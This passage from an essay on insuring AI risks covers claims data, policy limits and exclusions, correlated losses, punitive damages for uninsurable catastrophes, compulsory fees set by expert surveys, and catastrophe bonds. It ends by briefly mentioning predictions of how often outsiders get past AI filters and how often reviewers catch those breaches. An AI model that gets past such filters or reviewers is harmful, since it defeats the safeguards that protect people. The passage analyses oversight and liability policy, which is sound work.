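Insurers could also use claims to score evaluators. Suppose evaluator A approved the systems of 2,000 customers, 20 of whom later made a claim, and evaluator B approved the systems of another 2,000, 40 of whom did. If the two groups had the same underlying risk, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The insurer would still have to check that B's customers were not in riskier businesses. These claims would provide a record of outcomes, though of ordinary harms, and insurers would have to share it for the public to benefit.

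Insurance data are sparser for catastrophes, partly because policies have limits. A customer with $50 million of cover claims $50 million whether the loss is $60 million or $60 billion, so the insurer's records show a smaller share of larger losses. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the highest limits on specialist AI policies at $25 million to $50 million. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million, while Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own funds.

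Exclusions keep some losses out of the insurance record altogether. By April 2026, American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. A standard exclusion for generative AI has been available since January 2026. Insurers don't have to use the exclusions once they are approved, and AIG, which requested one, said it had no plans to. But CSIS expects such exclusions to become much more common as companies renew their policies.

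This withdrawal is weak evidence about how dangerous AI is, because an insurer may refuse a risk either because it thinks the risk is high or because it can't estimate it. CSIS emphasises the second reason, since insurers often do not know which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. They also have no stable loss figures. Losses from false content produced by AI systems or their users have ranged from 812 Canadian dollars, for an airline chatbot's mistake, to $25 million, for a fraud that used fake images of a company's executives.

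Insurers also worry that one faulty model could cause losses for 1,000 or 10,000 customers at once. Until that happened, all those customers' clean records would count as a single case. Claims from such a failure could exceed the insurer's capital. The Institute for Law & AI notes that volatile losses already force insurers to hold larger reserves, which limits how much risk they can accept.

A long claims history would not fully solve the problem. Cyber insurers began with data breaches, on which they had some figures because state laws required companies to report breaches, and then gathered their own claims data on other attacks. But as the Institute for Law & AI recounts, they did not foresee the surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums afterwards. Past claims may be no better a guide to AI losses, because developers change their models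 at least as quickly as attackers change their methods.

Governments have sometimes agreed to cover losses that private insurers would not. The United States did this in 1957 for nuclear accidents and in 2002 for terrorism. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a similar arrangement for the largest AI losses. This could make more insurance available, but private insurers would have no money at stake in the losses the government covered, and so less reason to estimate how likely those losses were.

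### Bringing part of the penalty forward

Courts can't make anyone pay for some catastrophes. In the AXRP podcast interview *28 - Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil says these include human extinction, any disaster that stops the courts from working, and any disaster too costly to insure. A developer that killed a million people could not pay the damages, and no plausible insurance policy would cover them.

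Weil proposes making developers pay for such risks before a disaster happens. When a smaller accident suggests that a developer was also risking an uninsurable disaster, a court would add punitive damages for that risk to the ordinary compensation. If the court found that the incident had a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a $1 trillion disaster, the punitive damages would be $100 million. The developer's insurer would therefore see larger and more frequent claims.

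The difficulty is that the 1 in 10,000 figure is uncertain. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000, the right sum would be $1 billion. The same uncertainty limits near misses as evidence, and here it affects how much a company must pay. The method also requires someone who has been harmed and can sue. If a reviewer stopped an attack in time, there would be no victim to sue, however close the attack had come to disaster.

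In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) also objects that punitive damages of this kind would be unprecedented and might be unconstitutional. Trout adds that courts' estimates would vary widely from case to case, and that developers might gain more from spending on good lawyers than on safety.

Trout proposes a compulsory government scheme in which developers would pay a fee based on the probability and size of each possible disaster. Experts would estimate the probabilities in a survey that uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a relative of peer prediction. This method asks people for their own answer and a forecast of everyone else's, and pays more for answers that turn out more common than people predicted. A developer's estimate would not affect its own fee, and the government would fine collusion and reward whistleblowers. These rules address lying, but if most of the experts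 honestly underestimated a risk, the rules would not correct the mistake and every developer's fee would be too low.

### Money without a record

Insurers have a better reason to estimate well because they pay for their mistakes, but that doesn't show them or anyone else whether their estimates are accurate. Like Oz, the unskilled fund manager, an insurer that underprices the risk of a catastrophe collects money in most years and owes an enormous sum in a rare one.

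Suppose two insurers offer a developer $1 billion of cover against a loss that has a 1% chance of happening each year. The strict insurer charges $12 million a year and the lenient one charges $2 million, so the developer chooses the lenient one. There is a 90% chance of no claim in ten years. In that case, the lenient insurer will have earned $20 million and the strict one nothing, and an observer could easily conclude that the lenient one had judged the risk better.

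The lenient insurer can still expect to lose $8 million a year. But if it has only $200 million in capital, it can't pay more than that, so its expected cost is only about $2 million a year. Its premium covers that, so leniency costs it nothing on average. This is why Trout would accept only insurers with high ratings for financial strength. Those ratings also come from private agencies, but an insurer's capital is much easier to check than the probability of a catastrophe.

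Catastrophe bonds could reduce the problem of insolvency. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that developers issue them to investors, who would accept the risk of a disaster in return for high interest. Investors normally pay at the start and lose the money if the disaster happens. The bonds' prices could also change daily as people learned more. Before 2007, however, the prices of mortgage securities largely reflected the same mistake as their ratings, even though investors had their own money at stake.

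One advantage of a premium over a rating of "very low" is that it is a number. According to Trout, insurers would probably charge about 6% to 10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI cover, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. The price includes expenses, profit and a large allowance for ignorance as well as the expected loss, so a premium of 8% does not mean that the insurer expects a total loss once in 12 years. But if the insurer had to publish its estimate of the expected loss separately, others could compare it with the developer's own assessment.

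A regulator could also require the insurer to register the predictions behind that estimate, such as how often outsiders will get past the filters and how many of those breaches reviewers will catch. Each year the regulator could score these predictions and, if they had been too optimistic, raise the capital the insurer must hold. Leniency would then cost the insurer money before any catastrophe occurred, but its estimate of the catastrophe itself would remain untested.
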